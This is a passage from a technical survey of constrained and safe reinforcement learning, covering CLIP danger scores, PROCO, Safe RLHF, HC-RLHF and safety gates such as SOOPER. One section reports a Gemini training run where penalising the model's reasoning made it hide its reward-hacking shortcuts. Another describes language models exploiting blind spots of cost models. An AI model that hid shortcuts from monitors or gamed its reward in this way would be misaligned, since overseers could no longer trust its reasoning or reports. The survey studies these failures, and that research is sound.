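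A larger weight would probably not have helped. Over about 180,000 steps, the danger score had a standard deviation of only 0.0065 and never fell below 0.59, so the new term is nearly constant. Adding a constant has the same effect as lowering the cost limit. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 100 would effectively lower the limit from 25 to about 12.6. A score this steady may reflect the wording of the sentences more than the scene, a position *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) takes in its title.

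Averaging also discards the timing, so even a perfect hazard detector would lose its advance warning. An epoch in which every warning comes one second before a crash has the same average score as one in which every warning comes one second after.

### What "without anticipation" means

The paper's subtitle is "Safety Gains Without Anticipation". To test whether the score anticipates collisions by rising before they happen, Tetteh and Fleming recorded 360 racing episodes, half from a policy trained with CLIP and half from one trained without it. Among steps with no contact, they compared the scores of those followed by a collision within a set time, from 0.04 to 1.6 seconds, with the scores of the rest. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a random step with a collision ahead has a higher score than a random step without one, and is 0.5 for a score that doesn't help distinguish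 them.

All 96 results for the four CLIP signals were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores were lower on average before a collision. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614, because collisions tend to come late. A low score sometimes helped predict a collision, but a danger score that falls before a crash would push the penalty in the wrong direction.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026) had shown a CLIP danger score rising several steps before the cost on the same racing task, but only in a single rollout, where such a rise could easily occur by chance. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure warning times in their other simulators, so CLIP might still anticipate collisions there.

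### Two baselines, two conclusions

The racing task is the last of the three levels of FormulaOne, from Safety-Gymnasium. A car has 1,000 steps to follow a walled track through seven goals, with 200 barriers in the way. Tetteh and Fleming count an episode as a violation if its cost exceeds 25 and as a catastrophe if it exceeds 100. They trained each policy for a million steps and tested it on 20 episodes:

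| Method | Training runs | Test episodes | Catastrophes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP, calibrated gate | 5 | 100 | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched settings | 2 | 40 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, unmatched settings | 3 | 60 | 18.3% | 26.7% |

CLIP appears to triple catastrophes compared with the matched baseline, but to cut them by more than half compared with the unmatched one. The matched baseline is the fairer comparison because the unmatched one used 10 update iterations per epoch instead of 40 and started its multiplier at 0 instead of 0.001, and those settings have nothing to do with CLIP. However, the matched baseline's 2.5% catastrophe rate is only one episode out of 40.

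The matched baseline's average cost also depends on when it is measured. In the final training epoch it was 20.9, slightly below the CLIP version's 22.4, but over the last ten epochs it was 41.4, against 22.5 for the CLIP version. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the comparison is not reliable evidence about safety, which seems right.

They also removed one component at a time, with three seeds per version. Without the gate, the final training cost rose from 30.5 to 40.2, although it fell on one seed. Without the danger term, it rose from 40.2 to 40.7. With so few seeds, their statistical test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference.

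### Low cost from a car that hardly moves

None of these policies learned to drive the track. In a separate test of 20 policies over 1,000 episodes, no car reached the first of the seven goals. Across the six methods tested, average cost correlated at 0.99 with progress towards the goal. PPO, which ignores cost, made the most progress and had an average cost of 342. The calibrated CLIP version made about a sixth as much progress and had a cost of 16.

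Tetteh and Fleming use the term degenerate safety for a low cost combined with almost no reward from the task. A parked car meets any cost limit, and Safety Gym's ranking rule places it above every car that drives the route and exceeds the limit. Its low cost doesn't show that it can drive safely, because it hasn't faced situations where driving is dangerous. Movement doesn't explain all the differences in cost, though. Four of the six methods travelled similar distances, yet the highest of their costs was 2.5 times the lowest.

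The lack of progress was hard to see in the training logs because the logged return included the CLIP bonus. The calibrated CLIP version had a logged return of 31.8, nearly all of it from that bonus. In testing, its return from the task itself was 0.06, while reaching a single goal is worth 10.

The "safety gains" in the subtitle come from MetaDrive, a traffic simulator. The table gives the share of catastrophic episodes there and on a task from Bullet Safety-Gym, in which a car drives to a goal among puddles and a moving box:

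| Environment | Seeds per method | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The improvement on Hard has a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. But when Tetteh and Fleming repeated the CLIP training with five seeds, the rate was 27.6%, which would remove most of the gain. Inactivity may also explain part of the improvement. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes on Hard had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without CLIP.

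The danger term had almost no effect on the multiplier in these runs either, so any real benefit must come from the reward bonus. In sample videos from Hard, the gate was almost fully open most of the time (medians between 0.90 and 0.98). The car therefore earned a bonus of roughly 0.06 per step almost regardless of what the image showed, so it is hard to conclude that CLIP was recognising hazards.

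### One planning task with six constraint signals

The racing experiments changed the signal, the reward and sometimes the training settings together. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, October 2026) reports a small experiment that keeps the task fixed and varies the information about constraints. The experiment uses planning without policy training, so it isolates the effect of a bad signal on a search for safe actions.

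The planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 1,200 random action sequences, each eight steps long, and predicts where each would take the robot. It keeps the best 24, fits a new probability distribution to them and draws again. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the first four actions of the best plan, and the search starts again.

Their version, TierCEM, handles constraints in order of priority. Each constraint has a margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, which is positive when the constraint holds. TierCEM discards the plans that violate the most important constraint, then those that violate the next, and so on. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining plan, TierCEM keeps the plans that violate it least.

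In the experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a goal on a flat surface without entering a circular obstacle or leaving a square workspace. A negative distance in the table means the robot broke the constraint. Each row covers five seeds.

| Constraint signal | Closest distance to goal | Smallest obstacle margin | Smallest workspace margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.64 |
| Oracle (exact margins) | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
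| Learned by a neural network | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Learned from half of the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact margins plus random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact margins, wrong dynamics model | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

The network trained on the whole workspace did as well as the oracle. The noisy margins and those learned from half the workspace made the planner too cautious, and the robot stopped well short of the goal. With the wrong dynamics model, which had an 80% error in speed, the robot reached the goal but broke constraints in three of the five seeds.

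The noise probably causes caution because one unsafe step makes a whole plan unsafe. Suppose each of eight distance readings has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.35. A plan whose true distance from the obstacle stays at 0.4 then has at least one reading below zero about two times in three. The search also favours plans that look safer than they are because of errors, as policies do with a cost critic, but that effect was evidently weaker here.

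If the dynamics model is wrong, the planner instead looks up the correct margin for a place where the robot will not be. A cost critic predicts movement and danger together, so it can get both wrong at once.

Wrong margins can lead to violations as well as caution. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that wrong margins lead to caution and wrong dynamics to violations, but the network trained on half of the workspace happened to classify unfamiliar areas as unsafe. If it had classified them as safe, the planner could have sent the robot through the obstacle. The critics in the MICE experiments erred in that more dangerous direction.

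A second task, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, also suggests that learned signals can cause violations. With obstacle avoidance ranked above staying in a lane, the robot was inside the obstacle for 0.5% of steps when it had exact information and 10.4% when it used predictions learned from camera images. Both the dynamics and the margins were learned, so the test does not show which caused the increase.

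The planner can also avoid violations by stalling. In another test, the direct route to the goal passed through a forbidden area, and going around it meant leaving a permitted lane. When both constraints ranked above progress, the robot stalled and broke neither. When progress ranked first, it reached the goal but broke the lower-ranked constraint in all 20 seeds. Ranking progress first prevents stalling only by permitting violations, which is acceptable if the violation is leaving a lane but not if it is hitting a pedestrian.

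Stalling also requires a robot that can stop in time. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues repeated the test with a body that has momentum and a maximum braking rate of 1.2. From a speed of 2, it needs 2² / (2 × 1.2) = 1.67 units to stop. The obstacle was only 1.6 units away, so the body hit it.

### PROCO: a cost function written by a language model

A state can still be safe even though a violation has become unavoidable, as when a moving body can no longer stop in time. Recordings of careful behaviour can contain many such states. If an operator halts a robot just before it hits a wall, the recording shows no violation, and an algorithm trained on it may treat driving towards walls as harmless. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced PROCO, which uses a language model to supply the missing knowledge about hazards.

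PROCO gives the language model a written description of the safety rule and of the robot's sensor readings, and prompts it to write a short program that labels a state as safe or unsafe, with near misses labeled unsafe. PROCO then tests the program on 100 known unsafe states and on the safe recordings. The program must flag all of the unsafe states and should flag between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times.

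In one task, coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard is unsafe. The first program used that distance for hazards and flagged 2% of the safe states as unsafe. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 metres. In another task, which limits a walking robot's speed, a program with a 5% safety margin still missed two of the 100 unsafe states. The sensors report the speed at the end of a step, and the robot can exceed the limit during the step.

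These checks are an important difference from the CLIP experiments, where nobody tested the danger sentences against known collisions before training. A person can also easily inspect a program, see that it uses 0.45 metres, and change that distance.

PROCO next trains several neural networks to predict the robot's next state. It uses them to simulate slightly altered actions from recorded states, and keeps the predicted outcomes that the program labels unsafe. It learns from these simulated violations which states lead unavoidably to danger, and an existing offline algorithm uses the result to train the policy.

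Because the labels are cautious, PROCO needs to predict only one step ahead. Suppose a robot is 0.6 metres from a hazard and moves 0.15 metres closer at each step. It reaches the widened boundary of 0.45 metres after one step and the true boundary of 0.3 metres after two. When Xue and colleagues predicted five steps ahead, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41 times the safe level. The increase came from navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, and the speed-limit tasks stayed safe. As with the planner, a poor model of the robot's motion led to violations.

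The main experiments used 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each, and recordings from which all unsafe data had been removed except the 100 test states. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the data and 1 is the highest. A cost of 1, equal to 10 unsafe steps per episode, is the highest that counts as safe.

| Offline algorithm | Reward: alone | Reward: with PROCO | Cost: alone | Cost: with PROCO | Safe tasks: alone | Safe tasks: with PROCO |
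|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 0.14 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.11 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 0.19 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 | 8 |

Both cost and reward drop by a large amount. On five of the 15 tasks that FISOR with PROCO completed safely, its reward was 0.03 or less, about as low as the worst recorded run. Those five may be further cases of safety through inaction. The Ant and HalfCheetah results are more convincing because the policies incurred no cost and still earned about half of the highest recorded reward.

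Each part of PROCO contributed to safety. With FISOR, the average cost rose to 1.27 without the dynamics model, 1.51 without the instruction to be cautious and 1.45 without the checks on the program. Replacing the default language model, o4-mini, with DeepSeek R1 raised the average cost to 0.97, while Gemini 2.5 Pro left it almost unchanged.

Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO never changes a recorded state's rating from unsafe to safe, however inaccurate the dynamics model is. The guarantee is modest because an algorithm trained without examples of violations may rate almost no states as unsafe before PROCO is added.

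PROCO needs sensor readings from which a program can calculate the danger, so it does not work with camera images. Xue and colleagues considered using a vision-language model for images, but judged that such models cannot yet produce accurate enough cost functions for them, and that using one to evaluate every image would cost too much.

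## Safe RLHF: language models trained under a learned cost

PROCO could use a short program as its cost function because the danger could be measured as a distance or a speed. Nobody knows how to write such a program for harmful chatbot answers. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network to score harm and used its scores as the cost in a constrained problem. The algorithm is essentially PPO-Lagrangian with a learned cost. To their knowledge, they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat models on people's judgements. Jiaming Ji, one of the four joint lead authors, also led the work on Safety-Gymnasium.

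### Two judgements for every answer

In ordinary RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores. Labellers give only one preference per comparison, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer.

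Dai and colleagues had labellers judge helpfulness and harm separately, following the scheme from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset. Labellers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where safe meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm, privacy violation and financial crime. They then ranked pairs of answers by helpfulness and, independently, by harm. Labellers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A cost model therefore has to learn from safety labels on which people still disagreed about a third of the time.

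### A cost with a fixed zero

The cost model takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a number, C(x, y). For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, its training loss is

−log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂C(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless.

The comparison term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so costs of 3 and 1 give the same loss, 0.13, as costs of 103 and 101. A constraint needs an absolute scale, which the two sign terms supply by pushing the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of harmless ones below it. For example, if y₂ is harmless, a cost of 1 adds 1.31 to the loss and a cost of −1 adds 0.31.

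The comparisons matter too, because they show which of two harmful answers is worse. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

### The fine-tuning loop

The language model is now the policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The cost arrives with the last token, so each answer is a complete episode. Dai and colleagues wanted C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer, but judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for an average:

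maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ −d.

R is the reward model's score for helpfulness, and both averages run over the training prompts and the model's own answers to them. PPO updates the language model with the usual Lagrangian mixture of reward and cost, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The multiplier follows

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ( average C + d ),

where α is a step size. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes small multipliers sluggish. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ² times the excess, so the penalty reacts a hundred times more slowly at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1.

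### Three rounds on a 2023 model

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model even by 2023 standards. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers per prompt, had them labelled, trained a reward model and a cost model, and fine-tuned the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they also looked for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added those prompts to the data.

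| Round | Cost limit (−d) | Cost model ranks a pair correctly | Cost model classifies an answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

On a separate set of evaluation prompts, labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of answers from the final model, Beaver-v3. Human judges also found Beaver-v3 much more helpful. Because people made these judgements, the fall in harm cannot be an artefact of the cost model's scoring. It is less clear how much the constraint contributed, because each round also added new labels and prompts.

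A separate comparison tested the multiplier against seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high or low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. All of these tests used single questions and answers rather than longer conversations. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later used almost the same training loop for models that also take images.

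### What a satisfied constraint promises

A language model satisfies the constraint if its answers to the training prompts have a low average cost, as scored by the cost model. It can still give harmful answers, because a low average allows some high-cost answers, the cost model can misjudge harm, and the language model may behave differently on other prompts.

Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, so a very harmless answer can offset a harmful one, unlike in Safety Gym, where a safe step costs 0. If every answer classed as harmful had a cost of 5 and every other answer a cost of −5, a limit of 0 on the average cost would allow half of the answers to be harmful, and a limit of −3 would still allow 20%.

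Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. They started one experiment from a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(0, C), so harmless answers count as 0. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. RePO in effect sets the limit to zero, so the multiplier can never fall, as in Wagner and colleagues' robot experiments.

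Two methods from July 2026 move further from Safe RLHF's training loop. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning with a constraint on each training example. It raises the probability of a standard refusal for each unsafe prompt, and relaxes, at a penalty, any constraints the model cannot meet. The method needs no pairs of answers, but it teaches the model only one way of being safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not change the language model's weights, and instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

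Constraining the cost of every answer prevents low-cost answers from offsetting high-cost ones, but it does not prevent harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless.

### One missed answer in ten

Imagine a chat model that gives 500 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, and a cost model that misses one harmful answer in ten. Training then removes 98% of the harmful answers that the cost model flags. The table shows two possible outcomes:

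| | Before training | After: missed answers stay the same | After: missed answers increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 450 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful and missed | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| All harmful answers | 500 | 59 | 129 |
| Share of harmful answers missed | 10% | 85% | 93% |

In the middle case, the language model has not learned to exploit the cost model. Training removed the harm that the cost model could detect, so the cost model misses most of what remains. An evaluation using the same cost model would find 9 harmful answers instead of 59.

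The last case adds over-optimisation. A full answer to a dangerous question can earn a high score for helpfulness, and if the cost model misses the danger, no penalty offsets that score. Training therefore makes such answers more common, much as it favours actions whose costs a critic underestimates. Flagged answers have fallen fiftyfold, but harmful answers only about fourfold. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the equivalent problem with reward models, where training produces unfamiliar answers that score well but are no better.

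Dai and colleagues found answers that might fool a cost model in this way. When asked about murder weapons, the model from their first round refused, gave harmful information anyway, and then refused again. They regard such answers as an intermediate stage in training a model to be both helpful and harmless.

Their main protection was probably the repeated labelling. In the last column of the table, people labelling the new answers could find the 120 misses, and the next cost model could learn from them, but relabelling cannot help with harm that the labellers overlook. Classification accuracy fell from 95.6% to 84.5% after the first round, perhaps because the easy cases had gone, though the deliberately difficult prompts could also explain it.

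### A confidence bound on the cost

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different error, which comes from estimating the average cost on a limited number of prompts. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the language model under a stricter constraint,

average C + K × (standard deviation of C) ≤ τ,

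where τ is the cost limit and K is larger when there are fewer samples. It then tests the trained model on prompts held back from training. From the n costs in this test, it calculates an upper confidence bound,

average C + t × (standard deviation of C) / √n,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above τ, the method returns no model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost in the test is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.10 with 4,000 prompts, so the model passes, but 0.12 with 400 prompts, so it fails.

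Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF returns a model above the limit with probability at most δ, which they set to 0.1. As with Haroon and Fleming's certificates, this probability is over all attempts, including those that return no model. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials do not show whether the test would reject a bad one.

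They also used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Part of this advantage probably comes from the extra margin HC-RLHF uses during training. For example, with batches of 64 answers, 4,000 held-back prompts and a standard deviation of 5, it would train toward an average cost about 3.4 below the limit. Safe RLHF might have met −9 too if it had been trained toward −12.4. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more harmless on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

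The bound applies to the cost model's scores, so it does not reduce the number of missed answers in the earlier example. HC-RLHF also omits the sign terms, so its cost model trains on comparisons alone. Adding 10 to every cost would not change that training loss, so an average below 0 does not establish that most answers are harmless or that labellers would call any particular share of them safe.

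Chittepu and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee assumes users send the same mixture of prompts as in training, but that users who want harmful answers may reword their questions until they get them.

### Several cost models at once

Work on over-optimisation has mostly used ensembles of reward models, which are groups of models trained for the same task. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes combining their scores either by taking the lowest or by taking the average and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the reward.

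When several cost models score the same answer, the cautious choice is to use the highest score. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest estimate from four cost critics, though for control tasks rather than language models. If four cost models each missed 10% of harmful answers independently, all four would miss only one harmful answer in 10,000.

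Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Models that share a starting network and a set of labels tend to make errors on the same inputs, much like the paired critics in the MICE experiments.

Taking the highest score also increases false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, again independently, the ensemble flags 18.5% of them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that even Safe RLHF's single cost model scores some harmless answers as unsafe. Its method replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty, which simplifies training, but it still needs a score that separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

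### A penalty on what the model wrote down

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, developers can check that reasoning for bad behaviour, but they can also penalise it by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

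The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over a small training run that was not part of any production model, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

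If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 459, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 888 to 801. The 61% fall in hacking terms would then mostly reflect less discussion of each shortcut in the reasoning.

This case used a penalty rather than constrained optimisation. The model had no cost limit to meet, so the case is not evidence that Lagrangian methods fail. It does show what can happen when a penalty depends only on visible evidence of bad behaviour. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut brings a penalty of 0.5. A shortcut the model mentions is then worth 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention is still worth 1. Increasing the penalty lowers the reward only for shortcuts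 the model mentions.

A cost limit would have the same weakness if the cost were measured from the same mentions. As the mentions disappeared, the measured cost would fall below the limit and the multiplier would fall with it, while the shortcuts continued. Google cites the run to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone gives developers a better chance of noticing the shortcuts, though it does not stop them.

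## SOOPER and other safety gates: blocking or replacing unsafe behaviour

Most methods covered so far influence behaviour through training, by changing the policy's reward or how much each update changes the policy. A safety gate compares an estimate of cost or risk with a threshold and intervenes if the estimate is too high. A gate on actions changes a single motor command, while a gate on rollouts hands the robot to another policy until the episode ends. A gate on training updates lets the robot finish its runs and changes only what it learns from them, so it cannot prevent the violations that trigger it. The confidence gate in the CLIP experiments only scaled a reward bonus, so it was not a safety gate in this sense.

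### Safety layers and shields

In 2018, Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed the safety layer, a final stage that corrects each action before the robot carries it out. It needs a safety signal c, such as closeness to a wall, that must stay below a limit C. From recorded data, it learns how the next value of the signal depends on the action a:

c′ ≈ c + g·a.

If the prediction is above C, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction down to C. Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit C is 1 and g is 1. The policy proposes an action of 0.5, which would take the signal to 1.3, so the layer cuts the action to 0.2. If the true g is 2, the signal reaches 1.2 and the robot breaks the limit, even though the layer calculated correctly. The layer also needs a signal that changes gradually, because it can't extrapolate from a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact.

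In the same year, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning. For a classical shield, someone writes the safety rule in a formal logic and a simplified model of everything in the environment that could affect safety. Software works out in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield replaces those actions with safe ones. A classical shield needs no cost samples because the person who wrote the model supplies all the information it uses. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026) points out that such models are often pessimistic, and that classical shields are practical only for known environments or simple rules. If the model omits a door that can swing into the robot's path, the safety proof does not cover collisions with it.

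### SOOPER: when to hand over to a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SOOPER, short for Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL. SOOPER starts with a policy that is safe but performs poorly, such as one that takes a long detour around every obstacle. Developers can train this policy in a simulator or on existing recordings. The agent then follows its own, more ambitious policy as long as the safe one could still take over and finish within the cost limit.

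At each step t, SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. If the condition holds, the agent takes the action. If it fails, the safe policy takes over and keeps control for the rest of the rollout.

Suppose the cost limit is 10, the agent has accumulated 6, and the estimated discounted cost of finishing under the safe policy is 3. The total is 9, so the agent continues. If the true cost of finishing is 5, perhaps because the car is moving too fast to brake before the next hazard, the expected total is already 11. The agent should have handed over earlier, while the safe policy could still finish within the limit. The opposite error reduces reward. If the estimate is 5 and the true cost is 3, the safe policy takes over although the agent still had room to continue.

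In the sum, the 6 is the cost the agent has observed so far, and the 3 is a forecast of the cost still to come. The gate depends most on the forecast early in an episode, when the agent has incurred little of the total.

To make the forecast pessimistic, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the robot's next state and adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever their predictions differ. If the penalty adds 2.5 to the forecast of 3, the total becomes 11.5 and the safe policy takes over in time. This protection fails if the networks all make the same wrong prediction. For example, they might all predict normal braking on a wet floor because their training data included no wet floors.

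### What the safety theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. The proof relies on the switching rule, under which the agent takes its own action only if the safe policy could afterwards finish within the limit, even in the worst model that fits the data. The expected total is therefore still within the limit when the safe policy takes over, and if it never takes over, the running total has stayed below the limit.

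The theorem assumes that:

- random disturbances are Gaussian and simply add to the next state;
- the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known bounds on how fast;
- the dynamics are no more complex than a known bound allows;
- the learned model's error bars contain the true dynamics throughout training;
- the safe policy meets the limit in every model that fits the initial knowledge.

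The last two matter most in practice. If the error bars are too narrow, the forecast can be too low, as in the example. If the safe policy is not actually safe, the gate has no safe alternative to switch to.

Even when every assumption holds, single rollouts can exceed the limit, because the theorem covers only the expected cost.

The theorem also requires a very large penalty for disagreement. Its weight is proportional to

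γ(1 + √n)β / ((1 − γ)σ),

where n is the number of state variables, β is the width of the error bars in standard deviations and σ is the size of the random disturbances. With γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 1, σ = 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the weight is 2,970. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add about 3 to the predicted cost of every step, three times the highest cost a step can have. With a limit of 10, the safe policy would keep control almost all the time. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat the weight as an adjustable setting. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, higher weights made compliance more robust and lower weights earned more reward.

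The main proof assumes the cost function is known, although the agent learns it in the experiments. An extension covers learned costs by adding the uncertainty in each predicted cost, provided the cost function meets similar conditions.

### Exploration inside the learned model

A gate alone would keep the agent safe but wouldn't teach it to outperform the safe policy. SOOPER does most of its learning in rollouts simulated by the neural networks, where violations do no harm. A simulated rollout ends as soon as the gate would hand control to the safe policy, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what that policy would have earned from that point. If the safe policy would earn 4 and the agent finds a route that earns 7 without triggering the gate, it learns to take that route.

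The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. Real data from those states reduces the uncertainty, which lowers the pessimistic forecasts and lets the agent go further before the gate intervenes. The problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, with no Lagrange multiplier.

Wendl and colleagues also bound the regret, the total reward lost over N episodes relative to the best safe policy. The bound is proportional to √N times a factor that measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If that factor grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Some earlier methods first explored without regard to reward, so they could guarantee good performance only at the end of training.

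### From simulated robots to a real car

In their main experiments, Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks with five seeds each. They compared it with SAILR, an earlier method that also falls back on a backup policy, and with CRPO and primal-dual optimisation, which have no gate during rollouts. Every method started from the same safe policy, trained under slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of a different length. The researchers averaged the cost over 128 rollouts and reported the highest average at any point in training, so unsafe behaviour early on counted even if the final policy was safe.

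SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and no other method that did so earned more reward. It also met the limit on the pole task when it learned from small greyscale images, using an image encoder trained in advance.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash counted more than a light touch. Over five seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the car ended with about twice the reward of the initial policy. The limit also held when the safe policy came from 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes) of real driving instead of a simulator.

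Further tests changed one part at a time. When simulated rollouts did not end at the handover, the agent received no signal that it was triggering the gate, and its costs stayed high. Adding random noise of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1 broke the Gaussian assumption but did not cause violations. These are good results for safety during learning, which most of the earlier methods do not attempt. But SOOPER assumes that the safe policy is conservative enough for its environment, and this was true in every test, so the tests do not show how badly SOOPER fails when it is false.

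### Risk gating when the agent cannot see everything

SOOPER needs reliable information about the current state. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) studies agents that lack it, such as an insulin pump that cannot observe what its user has eaten. The method summarises the last few observations and actions, then predicts the risk ρ that each possible next action will soon lead to a violation.

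The predicted risk affects the agent in three ways. It reduces the reward during training, and it blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold. It also changes the value of the remaining actions. Liu and colleagues train five critics and combine their highest and lowest estimates:

value = (1 − ρ) × highest + ρ × lowest.

If the critics' estimates for an action range from 4 to 10, a risk of 0.1 gives a value of 9.4 and a risk of 0.2 gives 8.8. If the critics agree, the value stays the same however high the risk is. When every action's risk is above the threshold, the agent takes the least risky one.

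The table shows results from two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each:

| Method | PointGoal: reward | PointGoal: cost | PointCircle: reward | PointCircle: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.37 | 109.87 | 25.15 | 278.48 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.14 | 90.27 | 23.11 | 264.59 |
| Risk gating | 5.39 | 36.93 | 10.86 | 106.47 |
| CUP | 2.30 | 41.67 | 5.16 | 96.07 |
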